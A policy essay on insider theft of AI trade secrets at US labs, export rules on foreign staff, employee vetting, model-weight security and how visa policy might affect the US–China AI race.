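The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. He moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

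Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that runs thousands of the chips as one supercomputer. The documents would have been more useful for building a data centre than for copying a particular model.

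While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card while Ding was in China to make it appear that he was at the office.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year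 in prison for the theft, with nearly $190,000 in restitution.

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with trying to record conversations through a device hidden behind a conference room television. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. His lawyer said the allegations were out of character.

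Alleged theft of AI secrets does not always involve another country. xAI accused Xuechen Li, a Chinese engineer with a doctorate from Stanford, of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI. He had just received about $7 million for his xAI shares, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). A judge dismissed a separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged him to take anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. If xAI's claims about Li are true, the secrets moved between two American companies, which would bring those companies closer together without directly reducing the US lead over China.

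In February 2026, prosecutors also charged a former Google hardware engineer, her husband and her sister, all from Iran, with stealing trade secrets. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* says the Google secrets concerned Pixel phones. The case therefore shows how insiders take files but has little to do with frontier AI.

These cases are too few to show which groups of employees are most likely to steal. They include only people who were caught, and investigators may look harder at Chinese and Iranian staff than at Americans. A security consultant told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he sells security assessments and gave no evidence for the number.

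### The rules on foreign staff

US export rules treat a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague may need the same licence as someone who emails it to Shanghai.

The rule is hard for AI companies to follow because their models can generate controlled information on request. A chip designer can restrict access to a file and record who opens it, but an AI model can produce the information without any such file. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

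Each licence covers one person and takes time to get, and that person must stay away from the controlled work until it arrives. Exceptions allow citizens of some partner countries to see certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

These restrictions could affect safety research more than capability research. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, researchers have to try to make it produce dangerous information, which may be controlled. According to Just Security, laboratories may need to exclude Chinese citizens from some of these tests, although most employees will never need controlled information.

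Officials also proposed a much broader limit, barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept it out of a June 2026 executive order. The order against Anthropic later that month briefly had the same effect within that company. In ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), a group of cybersecurity executives and experts warned that the restrictions could help America's adversaries more than hurt them.

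Rules about foreign persons also do not cover some of the people who worry the government. The export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, so a company could have given them access without breaking the deemed-export rule.

### What can vetting catch?

Just Security recommends stricter checks for employees whose access could do more harm:

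| Employee's access | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests for cyber, biological and similar dangers | Travel, business interests and continuing contacts in countries of concern |
| Ability to move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, finances, foreign influence and repeated checks |

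Background checks can reveal a hidden second job, large debts or regular contact with a foreign official, but are much less likely to predict what someone will decide three years later. Ding joined Google in 2019 and started copying files in 2022, so a check when Google hired him would probably have found nothing. Monitoring could have caught him, because he was uploading confidential files and someone else was using his identity card.

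California law makes private background checks harder. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant in writing, get permission and let the applicant request the report. A foreign spy could use the report to learn what the investigators knew. In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. The agencies could then give the company a recommendation without sharing secret evidence.

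Spies are so rare that even a good test mostly flags innocent people. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, and vetting catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would remove four spies and about 250 innocent employees.

The China Initiative shows the harm such mistakes can do. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud. Prosecutors later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Marine Corps Times. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, said automated tools should help human analysts judge context and intent, not replace them.

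### Should laboratories exclude Chinese researchers?

Some politicians think vetting can't solve the problem. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services, so even an honest researcher could be pressured into spying.

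This argument is serious because a questionnaire can't measure whether someone would give in if the police threatened their parents. But it is a stronger argument for limiting what any one employee can take than for banning a nationality, because foreign governments can also bribe or blackmail Americans. OpenAI trains all employees to beware of strangers who befriend them at a playground or offer them sex.

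Excluding foreign researchers can also send knowledge abroad. In 1950, the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he led missile development. Few researchers are that important, but an AI laboratory that dismissed all its Chinese staff would send away many people who knew its methods.

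The invented example gives a rough idea of how much the risk of theft would have to rise to cancel the benefit of migration. Suppose that stealing a model's weights would wipe out the whole American lead. If there were otherwise no chance of theft, the newcomers would have to raise the chance to 39 per cent to bring the average lead back down from 9.8 months to six. If the chance were already 50 per cent, they would have to raise it to about 69 per cent to cancel the benefit. Both are large increases, but the calculation ignores the harm that thieves could do with the model.

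Better protection for model weights would work against hackers and disloyal employees of any nationality. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that security reviews put both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 can stop criminals but may not stop a government like China's.

Reaching a higher security level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said these steps could slow development. A slowdown would hurt a company in a race more than it would hurt the public, because tighter security also leaves China with less to copy.

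The companies have started to improve their defences. Google restricts where employees' badges work and makes some engineers do sensitive work in rooms without outside phones or computers. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Access limits and weight security are therefore better first steps than a ban on foreign researchers. They also cover citizens and permanent residents, and they let most foreign staff keep working. Excluding foreign staff still makes sense for a few jobs, such as handling raw weights, if the company can't check the applicant properly and can't stop a single person from copying the weights.

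### Should visa policy speed AI up or slow it down?

Some safety groups want more foreign AI researchers in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* asks for faster immigration routes for "top AI talent" and tighter export controls. It justifies both as ways to keep America's edge in the AI race, so the immigration request includes people who would make models more capable as well as those who would make them safer.

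Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, and that the Trump administration could waste that lead by pushing Chinese researchers out. But a lead can also make the side that holds it less willing to accept limits, both in the models and in the history of arms agreements.

Some people who want a longer US lead in AI do not make visas a priority. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 headline recommendations, including security guidelines for model weights and action against distillation. None mentions immigration, although the publisher, the Institute for Progress, supports skilled immigration. If AI systems soon do most AI research, as some companies expect, extra human researchers may matter less than chips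 and security.

People who want to slow AI down have reason to doubt that more researchers would help. *Immigration policy that could slow AI*, a forum discussion, suggests changing the H-1B visa so that its holders can't work on some or all types of AI. The United States could then admit the same number of skilled people but steer them into other fields.

In the worked example, if excluding foreign researchers made American work take 5 per cent longer and the rival's work go 5 per cent faster, the United States would reach the dangerous capability after 37.8 months and the rival after 40. The capability would arrive 1.8 months later, but the American lead would shrink to 2.2 months. If the excluded researchers left AI altogether, the rival would still need 42 months and the American lead would be 4.2 months.

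A ban on AI work therefore makes most sense for researchers who would respond by leaving the field, and least for those who would join a rival, but a visa officer can't easily tell them apart. Large companies could also employ many of the barred researchers in London or Toronto, as American multinationals did after the H-1B cap fell in 2004, and development would then hardly slow.

Making it easier for safety researchers to get visas could do more for safety than keeping other AI researchers out. The government could, for example, exempt small safety non-profits from the new fees, or create a short visa for research fellowships. It would have to define safety research narrowly enough that laboratories couldn't use the same route to hire ordinary AI engineers, which would be difficult because the two kinds of work overlap.
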